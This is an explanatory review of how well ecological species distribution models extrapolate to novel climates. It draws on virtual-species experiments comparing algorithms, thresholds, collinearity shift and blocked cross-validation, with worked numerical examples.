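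In *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) used virtual species to compare 11 algorithms. They condensed 19 climate variables for Eurasia into three uncorrelated axes, which retain 82.6% of the variation. Each of their 16 species tolerates the climates inside a sphere in this space. The spheres share eight centres, with one of radius 1.5 and one of radius 2 at each. A species occupies every 10 km cell whose climate falls inside its sphere, and no others, so its limits are abrupt. Some climates inside a sphere don't exist anywhere in Eurasia. The rest make up the true niche that the algorithms had to recover.

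For each species, Qiao and colleagues cut Eurasia into six regions with equal shares of the species' range. They trained each algorithm on one region, using 10% of the occupied cells there as records, and tested it on the other five. They sorted the test cells into three classes:

- overlapping, if the climate lies inside a hull wrapped closely around the training climates;
- novel-combination, if it lies outside the hull but each axis is within its training range;
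- novel, if at least one axis is beyond its training range.

They scored the resulting maps with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of occupied cells that the map shows as occupied. Specificity is the share of empty cells that it shows as empty. The true skill statistic, or TSS, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In a test area with 100 occupied and 900 empty cells, a map that correctly marks 80 of the occupied cells but also marks 270 empty ones as occupied has a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.7 and a TSS of 0.5. A map that shows the species everywhere or nowhere has a TSS of 0, because either sensitivity or specificity is 1 and the other is 0.

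All 11 algorithms did well in overlapping cells and got worse as conditions became more novel. Six fell to a TSS near zero in novel conditions. Three of these (BIOCLIM, the convex hull and the minimum-volume ellipsoid) draw a boundary around the climates where the species has been recorded. Two others (kernel density estimation and Marble) identify dense clusters of records. The sixth, GARP, evolves a set of prediction rules.

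Their maps all showed almost no presences in novel climates, so they missed occupied cells but still classified empty ones correctly. Sensitivity therefore collapsed while specificity hardly changed. For the boundary-drawing algorithms, truncation explains this. BIOCLIM cuts off its prediction exactly at the limits of the training records, the convex hull slightly inside them, and the ellipsoid slightly beyond. GARP's failure is harder to explain because its response curve continued past the records, though unevenly.

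Maxent made the opposite error, with the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity of the 11 algorithms in novel conditions. Its curve continued some way past the training records before clamping began, which is a problem if predicted suitability is still high at that point.

The rule for converting suitability into presence probably made this worse. Qiao and colleagues used the lowest-presence threshold, which marks a cell as occupied if its predicted suitability is at least the lowest value predicted at any training record. Suppose 499 of 500 records have values above 0.30, and one at the edge of the range has 0.08. The threshold is then 0.08. If the clamped curve levels off at 0.10, the map marks every cell beyond that point as occupied.

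The generalised linear model came closest to the true niche. Qiao and colleagues measured this by the volume of the estimated niche and its overlap with the true one, calculated as the volume the two share divided by the total volume they cover. The linear model's simple curve neither stopped at the edge of the records nor stayed high beyond it, so its overestimates and underestimates were more balanced. The additive model, boosted trees, Maxent and an envelope method called ENFA all overestimated the niche on average.

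Qiao and colleagues warn against optimism about this result, since one region's records are compatible with infinitely many niches. They think the algorithms beat chance because many training regions included part of the boundary of a species' niche. For example, if temperature alone limits a species to places between 5 and 15 °C, and the training region runs from 0 to 9 °C, the data show the lower limit but would look the same if the upper limit were 12 or 25 °C.

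In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues simulated a resident and a migratory marine species off each coast of the United States. They trained boosted trees on data from 1985–2004 and predicted each month from 2005 to 2020. Accuracy mostly declined as conditions became more novel, but it sometimes rose when the new temperatures were close to the species' optimum. This is probably because boosted trees predict a constant value beyond their training range, which is nearly right around the optimum, where the species' response curve is almost flat.

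### More regions, different winners

In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained the algorithms on every possible set of one to five regions (62 sets) and scored each map against the species' whole range. Every algorithm improved with more regions, but Maxent and ENFA improved least, falling from among the better algorithms with one region to among the worst with five. The best algorithms with five regions were BIOCLIM, the ellipsoid, boosted trees and the two regression models. Two of these five algorithms had failed completely in novel climates.

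This reversal makes sense because adding regions turns extrapolation into interpolation. Once the records cover most of the niche, an algorithm that stays close to them misses little, while one that predicts generously still includes too many empty cells. Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend a generous algorithm for poorly known species and a conservative one for well-known species. However, occurrence records alone don't show how much of the niche they cover, though expert opinion or physiological measurements might. Ecologists call training on only part of a niche "niche truncation", and *Spatially nested species distribution models (N-SDM)* (Guisan, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) proposes nested models to overcome it.

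### Did the design favour some algorithms?

The spherical niches may have helped the generalised linear model. A climate (x, y, z) lies inside a sphere with centre (a, b, c) and radius r if

(x − a)² + (y − b)² + (z − c)² ≤ r².

Expanding the left side gives only constants, the three variables and their squares. A generalised linear model with squared terms, which ecologists often include, can therefore represent this boundary exactly. A species with a lopsided niche, or one that tolerates heat only in wet places, would be harder to fit.

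Assuming the right shape did not guarantee skill in novel conditions. The minimum-volume ellipsoid also assumes a shape that includes spheres, but its skill there still fell to near zero. It is the smallest ellipsoid that fits the records, so when the records come from one region, it is the wrong size.

The species also suited all the algorithms in some respects, because three uncorrelated axes determined where a species lived and no relevant variable was missing. Real species may depend on variables that nobody has mapped, and the mapped ones are usually correlated.

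The lowest-presence threshold made little difference to algorithms that predict zero outside their boundary, but it could greatly affect Maxent. Liu, Newell and White (2015), in *On the selection of thresholds for predicting species occurrence with presence-only data*, note that this threshold is very sensitive in small samples and sometimes marks the whole study area as occupied. They recommend the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, and show that it works even when random background points are used instead of true absences.

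Their argument is short. Suppose that a share s of the random points is in fact occupied. The points that the map shows as empty include the empty ones it gets right and the occupied ones it misses, so the apparent specificity is

(1 − s) × specificity + s × (1 − sensitivity).

Using this in place of the true specificity gives an apparent TSS of (1 − s) times the true TSS. Since s doesn't depend on the threshold, the threshold with the best apparent score also has the best true score. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on six virtual species in south-eastern Australia, generated with logistic formulas and random draws. The chosen thresholds barely changed whether the datasets had 50 or 5,000 presences and 50 or 5,000 random points.

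A better threshold might have reduced Maxent's false presences, but the best threshold for the sampled climates may not be the best for new ones. Santini and colleagues used Maxent, random forests and generalised linear models to project their 50 species to the climate of 2050. Even with the threshold that maximised TSS, converting the predictions to presence or absence made them considerably less accurate. In their review of 250 recent papers, 74% made this conversion.

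Qiao and colleagues used default or common settings because they wanted to test the algorithms as ecologists use them. Their ranking therefore applies to typical use, and careful tuning could change it.

The algorithms also received different data. Five of the six that failed use only presences, whereas the regression models, boosted trees, GARP and Maxent also use absences or background points. In the first experiment, Qiao and colleagues describe taking 10,000 of these points from the whole study area. If this means all of Eurasia, those algorithms received some information about climates outside the training region. That information would have been partly misleading, since some points treated as absences would have fallen where the species lives. In the second experiment, the points came only from the training regions.

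### Species that lag behind the climate

In Qiao and colleagues' simulation, a species lives wherever the climate suits it. *How to understand species' niches and range dynamics* (2012) lists several reasons why real species are often missing from suitable places or present in unsuitable ones. Migrants from good habitat can sustain a population where it would otherwise die out. When the climate changes, a species may not yet have reached newly suitable places or disappeared from places that have become unsuitable. A model trained on such a distribution does not learn the species' actual response to climate.

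Zurell, Jeltsch and colleagues (2009), in *Static species distribution models in dynamically changing systems*, tested how much this matters. Their process-based model simulates a butterfly, the plant its caterpillars eat, a competing plant, and a parasitoid, an insect whose young kill the caterpillars. The landscape is a 148 by 113 grid of 1 km² cells with real Swiss terrain. Each year, the model updates temperature and moisture, calculates how much of the food plant grows in each cell and how many butterflies it can support, moves the insects between cells, and lets them reproduce. Butterflies can therefore be absent from good habitat because they haven't reached it, or because parasitoids or chance events have wiped them out.

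The simulation ran for 100 years in a stable climate, then for 50 more. In half the scenarios, the climate warmed by 3 °C and rainfall decreased slightly during those last 50 years. The researchers also varied whether there were parasitoids, how fast the butterflies multiplied, how wide the plant's niche was, and whether the butterflies could travel up to one or five cells a year. Two settings for each of the five factors gave 32 scenarios, each run ten times. A virtual ecologist surveyed 1,000 cells without errors in year 100, trained a generalised linear model and boosted trees on the results, and tested their predictions against new surveys every ten years.

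This forecast involved little extrapolation in temperature, because most of the future temperatures already existed higher up the mountains. Average summer temperature was 21 °C at sea level and fell by 7 °C per kilometre of altitude. The terrain ranged from 269 to 3,854 m, so the training temperatures ran from about 19 °C in the lowest valleys to −6 °C on the highest peaks. Warming by 3 °C created new temperatures only in the lowest 430 m of the terrain. These were well above the 16.5 °C at which the butterflies multiplied fastest.

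The models still lost accuracy when the butterflies began to move. Zurell and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher value to a randomly chosen occupied cell than to a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a stable climate, the average AUC was above 0.9. The butterflies shifted southwards after year 115, and by year 120 the models had become less accurate in some scenarios. Without parasitoids, this happened only for butterflies that travelled short distances. By year 130 these butterflies had caught up, and the models, without retraining, were about as accurate as before. The temporary error therefore came mainly from the butterflies' delay in reaching all the areas that the models had correctly identified as having a suitable climate.

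A further shift after year 135 shrank the butterflies' range and made the two models' accuracy diverge. Without parasitoids, the boosted trees became more accurate because they predicted the growing number of empty cells well. The linear model predicted far too many butterflies. By year 150 it explained less than 20% of the deviance in five of eight scenarios, while the boosted trees explained at least 50%. Explained deviance measures how much better the predicted probabilities fit the data than a constant probability would.

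AUC understated this failure. Without parasitoids, the linear model's AUC fell, and it fell sharply where the plant's niche was narrow, but it stayed above 0.7, the usual threshold for a useful model, in every scenario. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not on whether they are too high. A model that gives every occupied cell 0.9 and every empty cell 0.8 has a perfect AUC of 1, yet it predicts butterflies almost everywhere and would badly mislead anyone who used it to estimate extinction risk.

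Boosted trees' success here does not show that they are generally better, because they did worse than an additive model in the missing corner of Zurell, Elith and Schröder's test. Zurell and colleagues attribute the success to the trees' ability to fit abrupt limits, and expect it only when the training data cover the species' whole niche, as they did here because of the mountains.

The difference between the two models disappeared when parasitoids were included, but the virtual ecologist had given the models the parasitoids' locations in every survey year. A real forecaster would have to predict the parasitoids' future distribution as well. The effect of dispersal also reversed. Butterflies that travelled short distances were now easier to predict, because those that travelled far could leave their parasitoids behind, which made the link between the two insects less regular.

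One response to such delays is to model movement explicitly. *Dispersal and extrapolation* describes hybrid models that combine habitat suitability with a rate of spread and need little information about the species. These models could correct for butterflies that arrive late, but not for a response curve with the wrong shape.

### Plankton at the end of the century

The relationship between climate and a species can also change when the model lacks an important input. Suppose the amount of plankton B is always 10 times the nutrient supply N, but researchers have measured only B and the water temperature T, which ranges from 5 to 20 °C. Warmer water currently has fewer nutrients, with N = 3 − 0.1T, so B = 30 − T. Later, changes in the ocean's circulation reduce the nutrient supply everywhere to N = 2.5 − 0.1T, so B = 25 − T. Plankton still respond to nutrients as before, but their relationship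 with temperature has changed.

Bardon, Ward and colleagues (*Testing the Skill of a Species Distribution Model Using a 21st Century Virtual Ecosystem*, 2021) call the lasting relationship "intrinsic" and the one in the data "apparent", terms they take from earlier work. Their simulated truth is the Darwin model, a process-based model of the world's oceans with 51 plankton populations in seven groups. Its intrinsic relationships stay fixed throughout the century. They sampled it at 3,586 combinations of place and month that match real ocean measurements, and trained additive models on temperature, light and four nutrients. They then used these models to predict the amount of plankton across the whole ocean surface for 1987–2008, the period of the samples, and for 2079–2100.

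For the earlier period, the models explained between 41% (zooplankton) and 71% (nitrogen-fixing plankton) of the variation in the amount of plankton, counting only places where the plankton were present and the models predicted them. For the end of the century, this share fell by 17 to 50 percentage points in most groups, and the zooplankton predictions became worse than assuming the same amount everywhere. For diatoms, a group of algae with glassy shells, the share fell only from 59% to 56%. But the models greatly exaggerated how much the diatoms' range would shrink, and this measure ignores the places where they wrongly predicted no diatoms.

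Part of the error came from where ships had taken samples. When Bardon and colleagues instead trained the models on 3,586 random combinations of place and month from the same years, the models explained 2 to 19 percentage points more of the variation for the earlier period and 5 to 46 points more for the later one. Larger samples helped much less. Even with the random samples, the models still predicted too much or too little plankton in broadly the same parts of the ocean.

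Bardon and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts mainly to changes in the apparent relationships. Their evidence is that new models fitted to data from the same places in 2079–2100 had different response curves. But the oceans also warmed, so some of the error could come from extrapolation, and the scores for the whole ocean combine both sources of error.

The invented plankton show how to separate them. Suppose the model holds its prediction constant above 20 °C, the edge of its training range.

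| Temperature | Prediction | Old relationship | New relationship | Error from extrapolation | Error from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 25 °C | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At 15 °C, the model reproduces the old relationship exactly, so all of the error comes from the change in the relationship. At 25 °C, half of the error comes from extending the old relationship incorrectly. If we knew only the total error of 10, the model's constant extrapolation would seem to cause twice as much error as it does.

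This calculation requires the value of the old relationship at 25 °C, which a formula provides here. In the Darwin model, as in the real ocean, there may be no place that had such conditions in the earlier period, so the old relationship would have no value for them. Chen and Xia identified this obstacle for measures of concept shift. Researchers could avoid it in a simulated ocean by running the model with the warmer water of 2100 but today's nutrient supply, and comparing the result with the full simulation.

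## Which changes in conditions cause the largest errors?

In the plankton example, the model went wrong because nutrient supply was not one of its inputs. A model can make a similar mistake even with every relevant input, if two of the inputs are strongly correlated in the training data. *Collinearity* (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2013) describes plant growth that depends only on rainfall, in a region where warm places are dry. To put numbers on this, suppose that growth is 10 times the yearly rainfall in metres, and that rainfall at the surveyed places is exactly 2 − 0.1T, where T is the temperature in °C. At those places, the formula 20 − T therefore gives the same growth, and so does the average of the two formulas.

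| Temperature | Rainfall | True growth | Rainfall formula | Temperature formula | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1.5 m | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 °C | 1.0 m | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 °C | 1.0 m | 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 °C | 1.5 m | 15 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

The surveyed places are like those in the top two rows, where all three formulas are exactly right, so no test on them can favour one formula. The bottom two rows combine temperature and rainfall in ways not found in the surveyed places, although each value is within its surveyed range. In a region where all four kinds of place are equally common, temperature and rainfall are uncorrelated, and the temperature formula is off by 5 in half the places. If the climate warmed by 3 °C and rainfall stayed the same, this formula would also wrongly predict that growth falls by 3 everywhere.

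Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, so using the wrong one usually reduces accuracy slightly in the training data too. Suppose two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is X₁ plus noise. If a model predicts the outcome as the average of X₁ and X₂, its typical error, excluding noise, is ½√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the inputs. At r = 0.9 this is 0.22. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, which is easy to overlook. At r = 0 the error excluding noise is 0.71, and at r = −0.9 it is 0.97, more than four times its value at r = 0.9.

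Some methods share an effect between correlated inputs by design. Principal component analysis replaces the inputs with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, and a regression on the first sum would use exactly the average above to make predictions. A random forest considers only a random selection of inputs at each split, so when the selection leaves out X₁, X₂ takes its place. Ordinary linear regression with 1,000 cases would put nearly all the weight on X₁, even at r = 0.9, but with few cases or many inputs its estimates are unstable.

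Correlations between climate variables change over time. Dormann and colleagues plotted the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall in four American cities, after removing the seasonal pattern. It varied by about 0.2 over the decades and sometimes changed sign.

### When the correlation disappears

Dormann and colleagues simulated data to find out which methods cope best with such changes. Each dataset had 1,000 training cases and 21 inputs. Twenty of the inputs formed four groups of five, with correlations inside each group, and the last was unrelated to the rest. The outcomes came from five formulas, ranging from one that used a single input to one that combined two inputs, their squares and their product. The researchers used each formula with eight strengths of correlation and repeated each combination 100 times, which gave 4,000 datasets. They then applied 23 methods to them.

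Every model was tested on five new datasets. The correlations between inputs were the same as in the training data in the first, somewhat stronger in the second and somewhat weaker in the third. In the fourth, only the high values of the inputs became less correlated, and in the fifth, all 21 inputs were independent. Each input kept roughly the same distribution throughout, so errors came mainly from the change in how the inputs varied together.

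Most methods predicted well when the correlations between inputs stayed the same, and small changes in either direction did little harm. When the correlations disappeared, errors grew and became much more variable, especially for models trained on strongly correlated inputs. A linear regression that was given the correct formula and only had to estimate the coefficients predicted almost perfectly in every test, so strong correlations in the training data did not prevent accurate prediction. The other methods failed because they also had to work out which inputs mattered and in what form.

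One of the best and simplest methods was a rule that kept only one input from any pair with a correlation above 0.7, choosing the one that better predicted the outcome on its own. Ridge regression, additive models and the lasso, a regression that can shrink slopes to zero, also did well. Stepwise linear regression, which started with all the inputs, their squares and their products and then removed terms, had a similar typical error, but its results were much more erratic. The same was true of random forests and boosted trees. Most methods designed for correlated inputs did no better than the simple rule.

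Dormann and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may have made that rule look better than it is. In four of the five formulas, at most one input from each group affected the outcome, so discarding the others lost nothing. In nature, several correlated inputs can affect the outcome at once. Their example is a caterpillar that grows faster in warm weather both because its own development speeds up and because its food plant grows more.

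### Collinearity shift compared with novelty

Chen and colleagues varied both the correlation between inputs and their range, which allowed them to compare the two kinds of change. They generated outcomes from three formulas:

- linear: 25 + 2X₁ + 1.5X₂ − 3X₃;
- quadratic: 25 + 2X₁ − 2X₁² + 1.5X₂ − 3X₃;
- product: 25 + 2X₁ − 2X₁² + 1.5X₂ − 3X₃ + 1.5X₁X₂.

Each input had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The three pairwise correlations between the training inputs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at the low level, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the medium level, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the high level. At each level, the researchers trained a linear model and a random forest on 1,000 cases.

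For the test data, Chen and colleagues kept X₁ and X₃ and redrew X₂ to give it one of 19 correlations with X₁, from −0.9 to 0.9. They then added 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2, 4 or 6 times the training range of X₂ to all its values, and called this multiple the novelty. If the training temperatures ran from 2 to 12 °C, a novelty of 0.4 would make every place 4 °C warmer, and a novelty of 6 would make it 60 °C warmer. Combining three formulas, three levels of training correlation, 19 test correlations, seven levels of novelty and two algorithms gave 2,394 set-ups, and they ran each one 1,000 times.

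The table gives the approximate novelty up to which a model's root mean square error (the square root of its average squared error) stayed below twice its baseline. The baseline is the same model's error when neither the correlation nor the range had changed.

| Correlation in training | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.2, if the correlation changes by less than 0.9 |

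As a general rule, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping novelty below 0.4 and the change in correlation below 0.9. These limits are rough, because the experiment tested no novelty values between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 2. The figures come from their November 2022 preprint. Chen, Liang and Feng (2023) published a revised version in *Global Ecology and Biogeography* under a new title that begins *Influence of model complexity, training collinearity*.

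The experiment does not completely separate the two kinds of change. 1,000 values drawn from a normal distribution usually span about 6.5 standard deviations, so a novelty of 0.2 raises X₂ by about 1.3. Only about 3% of its values then exceed the training range. But if X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9 in training, X₂ typically stayed within about 0.44 of the value expected from X₁. A rise of 1.3 is three times that, so most test points combine X₁ and X₂ in ways at or beyond the edge of what occurred in training, even though the correlation is still 0.9. This helps to explain why the same novelty harms predictions more after training on strongly correlated inputs.

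The measured collinearity shift is also incomplete, because it describes only X₁ and X₂. When the training correlation is high, X₃ closely follows X₁, so if X₂ now falls when X₁ rises, it must usually fall when X₃ rises too. A large shift in the correlation between X₁ and X₂ therefore also shifts the correlation between X₂ and X₃.

### Why novelty hid the effect of collinearity shift

Chen and colleagues found that a change in correlation affected the error less as novelty increased. This happened with the random forest up to a novelty of about 0.4, and with the linear model when the training correlation was medium or high.

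For the linear model, a simpler case with two inputs shows why. Suppose that the model has the correct formula and must only estimate its coefficients. Leaving out the noise in the test outcomes, its expected squared error is approximately

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2(1 − rs)/(1 − r²) + d²/(1 − r²)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of training cases, r and s are the correlations in training and testing, and d is the distance by which X₂ has moved. Collinearity shift affects only the middle term in the square brackets, and novelty only the last. The table uses σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and r = 0.9, and gives the square root of the result.

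| Novelty | Error, correlation still 0.9 | Error, correlation now −0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.118 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.158 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.415 | 1.416 | 1.0 |

Reversing the correlation adds about 0.004 to the squared error in every row. But the error due to novelty grows with the square of the distance, so the reversal soon makes little difference to the total. A researcher who corrected only for novelty would still see the error from collinearity shift.

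The reason is different for the random forest. Once X₂ passes the edge of its training range, the forest's prediction no longer changes with it, so the error depends mainly on how far the true outcome has moved. With the linear formula, a novelty of 6 raises X₂ by about 39 and the true outcome by about 58. The forest can reproduce only the small part of that rise within the training range, and the remaining error is so large that the correlation hardly matters.

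The two-input case also shows that a doubled error can still be small. At a novelty of 0.4, the linear model's error is more than three times its starting value but only a fifth of the noise in the data. Chen and colleagues report limits relative to each model's starting error, which was generally larger for the random forest. Doubling the random forest's error is therefore probably more serious than doubling the linear model's, even though both count equally towards the limits.

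### What the linear model was given

The linear model in this comparison had exactly the terms of the formula that generated the data, so it only had to estimate the coefficients, which is much easier than discovering the formula. Its errors could come only from slight inaccuracies in those estimates. Chen and colleagues also gave the random forest the squared and product terms to make the comparison fair, but extra inputs do not allow a forest to continue a trend.

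Leaving out one term would greatly increase the error. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the outcomes followed the product formula, a model without X₁X₂ would have an error of about 1.5 even with no novelty. At a novelty of 0.4, its error would be about 4.2, compared with about 0.07 for a model with the full formula. The missing term is 1.5X₁X₂, so the effect of X₁ changes more as X₂ moves further from its values in the training data.

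The comparison can therefore show how much accuracy a linear model loses in its best case, when the only errors come from imprecise coefficients, and that a random forest fails to extrapolate even with all the right inputs. It cannot show that a linear model is safer when nobody knows the formula, and Chen and colleagues recommend one only if the researcher knows the true inputs and the form of each relationship. The stepwise regression in Dormann and colleagues' study is closer to ordinary practice because its terms were selected from the data, and it was far less reliable than the regression with the correct formula.

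### Does novelty always matter more?

Chen and colleagues conclude that novelty generally causes larger errors than collinearity shift. They calculated how much of the variation in error each factor explained, first with only the two lowest levels of novelty (0 and 0.2) and then adding higher ones. Novelty explained the most variation for the random forest in every calculation, but for the linear model only after they added higher levels. With only the two lowest levels, the correlation in the training data explained the most variation in the linear model's error, followed by collinearity shift.

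The ranking thus depends on how large a change of each kind the experimenter allows. A correlation can change by at most 2, from 1 to −1, but an input can move any distance from its training range. Chen and colleagues chose their novelty levels with published estimates of climate change in mind. Those estimates reach about 0.6 in North America by one measure and about 6 worldwide by another, but they are only a loose guide to which levels are realistic because they measure distances between whole climates rather than multiples of one input's range.

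In real data, novelty and collinearity shift were associated with similar losses of accuracy. Feng and colleagues modelled 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials with Maxent, using up to four climate variables at a time. They divided each species' records into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. Average AUC was 0.69 when the groups were mixed in a checkerboard across the map and 0.64 when they were separate blocks. Across all these tests, when each kind of change increased by the same amount relative to how much it varied, the true skill statistic fell by 0.03 with novelty and 0.02 with collinearity shift, and AUC fell by 0.01 with each. These are statistical associations, since nobody could change one while holding everything else about the landscape fixed.

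Neither the strength of the correlations between variables in training nor the exclusion of highly correlated variables made a detectable difference. This seems to contradict the success of the simple selection rule in Dormann and colleagues' simulation, but they kept the better predictor of each pair, whereas Feng and colleagues chose at random among variables that were not too strongly correlated. Random selection can discard the variable that limits the species. Maxent also reduces the influence of redundant variables by itself, so there was less to gain from removing them. Removing them also does not ensure that the remaining correlations will hold elsewhere, because a strong correlation does not necessarily change more than a weak one.

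Converting the inputs to principal components is another common remedy. De Marco and Nóbrega (2018), in *Evaluating collinearity effects on species distribution models*, tested it on virtual species in South America. The species covered 15 preferred climates, each with a narrow and a broad tolerance. Models trained on 19 correlated climate variables were less accurate and more variable than models trained on the components, and the difference was larger for simple envelope models than for complex ones such as Maxent. De Marco and Nóbrega recommend components for this reason, but their experiment did not change the correlation between training and prediction. Feng and colleagues object that components are calculated from the correlations among the inputs, so a collinearity shift distorts them too. The average of X₁ and X₂ at the start of this section is such a component, and it worked well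 at a correlation of 0.9 but badly at −0.9.

### New temperatures near the optimum

The same amount of novelty can also cause very different errors, depending on where the new conditions fall on a species' response curve. Allyn and colleagues (2024) simulated species using response curves they set themselves and observed sea surface temperatures from the California Current and the Northeast US Shelf. Their boosted trees sometimes became more accurate when new temperatures were close to a simulated species' optimum.

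Warming made new conditions more common in summer and autumn but less common in winter and spring, when unusually cold water became rarer. As a result, novelty did not simply increase from year to year. The usual decline in accuracy began before the new conditions were clearly distinguishable from the training conditions.

The flatness of the response curve near the optimum explains only part of the exception. Suppose that a fish's probability of being present is exp(−(T − 18)²/32), which reaches 1 at 18 °C and falls on both sides. Suppose also that a boosted-tree model has learned this curve perfectly up to the warmest training temperature and holds its prediction constant above it. The table shows the results 2 °C above the warmest training temperature, for three possible values of that temperature.

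| Warmest training temperature | New temperature | Prediction | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 20 °C | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 22 °C | 24 °C | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 °C | 32 °C | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The error is largest on the steep side of the curve, smaller near the optimum, and tiny at 32 °C, where the fish is almost certainly absent. This pattern explains why accuracy need not fall much in new conditions, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

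Accuracy can rise because outcomes are also easier to predict near the optimum. If chance decides whether the fish is present, even someone who knew the true probability would be wrong 39% of the time at 22 °C, where the probability is 0.61, but only 12% of the time at 20 °C, where it is 0.88. Warming that moves a cold region towards the optimum can therefore make predictions there more accurate, even if the model is unchanged. The benefit ends when the water warms further. A model trained on data up to 18 °C would still predict a probability of 1.00 at 24 °C, where the true value is 0.32.

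Real marine heatwaves can suddenly bring novel ocean conditions. In *Data integration improves species distribution forecasts under novel ocean conditions* (2025), a study of albacore tuna during heatwaves, every type of model became less accurate as novelty increased. Models that combined several data sources through a joint likelihood, which fits them together without treating them as one uniform dataset, performed better than models that pooled the data.

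## Does a good cross-validation score mean a model will extrapolate?

Researchers usually have no outcomes from novel conditions, so they judge models by cross-validation, which scores a model on available data held back during fitting. In random cross-validation, they divide the records at random into groups called folds, for example ten. They fit the model to nine folds, predict the tenth, and repeat this until they have held out each fold once. The average of the ten scores is the estimated accuracy.

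Random folds all cover much the same conditions, so the average score across them measures interpolation. For the invented butterfly surveyed at 2 to 12 °C, every fold contains only sites in that range. A model that predicts f therefore gets exactly the same score as one that predicts g, even though f keeps rising above 12 °C and g falls.

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* compares how far the test points are from their nearest training points with how far the places where the model must eventually predict are from theirs. With random folds, the test points were much closer, both on the map and in the values of the inputs. The exception was a survey with points scattered at random over the whole area, where the places to be predicted were just as close to the data as the test points were.

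### Neighbours that give away the answer

Places close together tend to have similar outcomes, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Suppose the correlation between the outcomes at two sites is exp(−d/100), where d is the distance between them in kilometres. A model could ignore every cause of the outcome and predict a site's deviation from the overall mean by multiplying the nearest training site's deviation by this correlation. It would explain exp(−2d/100) of the variation, which is 90% if the nearest training site is 5 km away, as it might be with random folds, but 37% at 50 km and less than 1% at 300 km.

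A flexible model can do something similar without location data, because the combination of temperature, rainfall and other inputs often identifies a place. Heinke, Müller and Gerten (2023), in *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context*, used artificial maps to show that a random forest can then reproduce any spatial pattern in its training data, even one unrelated to the inputs. Fitting such an unrelated pattern also changed how the forest used its inputs and hid their real relationship with the outcome, so it predicted less accurately on data with a different spatial structure. Heinke and colleagues suggest that generalised linear or additive models may do better in such cases.

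*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lizard that spread through a group of islands from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations because of this history, and similar climates because they are close together. A model could therefore predict the lizard's distribution from climate even if climate had no effect on where the lizard lives.

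Journé, Barnagaud and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Correlative climatic niche models predict real and virtual species distributions equally well*, using 132 European land species chosen at random from three groups of vertebrates and two of plants, and 1,320 invented species whose distributions had no causal link to climate. Species distribution models based on climate predicted the real species no more accurately than the invented ones. For the real species, accuracy depended mainly on the size of each species' range.

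An accurate map of where a species lives now is therefore weak evidence that climate determines its range, although climate may still matter to the real species. If the climate zones moved north, the models would predict that the invented species moved with them, even though nothing in the simulation would make the species move.

### Holding out whole blocks

Blocked cross-validation holds out whole groups of related records. A block can be a region, a run of years, an individual animal, a branch of an evolutionary tree or a range of values of an input. A related method tests one record at a time and excludes from the training data every record within a chosen distance of it, called the buffer.

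Roberts and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables, with interactions, limiting factors and a disease that excluded it from some places. The researchers fitted a random forest to each landscape and measured its true error by predicting abundance in the other 99. Random cross-validation gave error estimates much too low. Blocks and buffers gave estimates much closer to the true error, particularly when the researchers left out test cells whose conditions had no counterpart in the training data.

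The blocks had to be substantially wider than 10 cells, the approximate distance over which the model's errors were correlated. A buffer of about that distance was enough, probably because a test cell at the edge of a block still has training cells next to it, whereas a buffer surrounds every test cell. All 100 landscapes came from the same simulation, so this experiment shows that blocks can estimate errors in new places, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so for novel ranges.

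The same problem arises with repeated observations of the same animals. Roberts and colleagues modelled the habitat choices of 43 satellite-collared elk in Alberta. Random folds split each elk's positions between the training and test data, and the model appeared to predict extremely well. Holding out whole animals gave lower and much more variable scores.

Blocks can also improve the choice of model. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues generated the body masses of 50 species from a quadratic function of latitude, with closely related species deviating from it in similar ways. They then chose among eight polynomials of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation picked the right one in at most 18% of 100 simulations and often picked one that was too complex, which is especially risky when a polynomial has to extrapolate. Blocking by relatedness improved the choice. A regression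 that accounted for relatedness directly did best, picking the right polynomial 60% of the time, but its estimate of its error was still too low.

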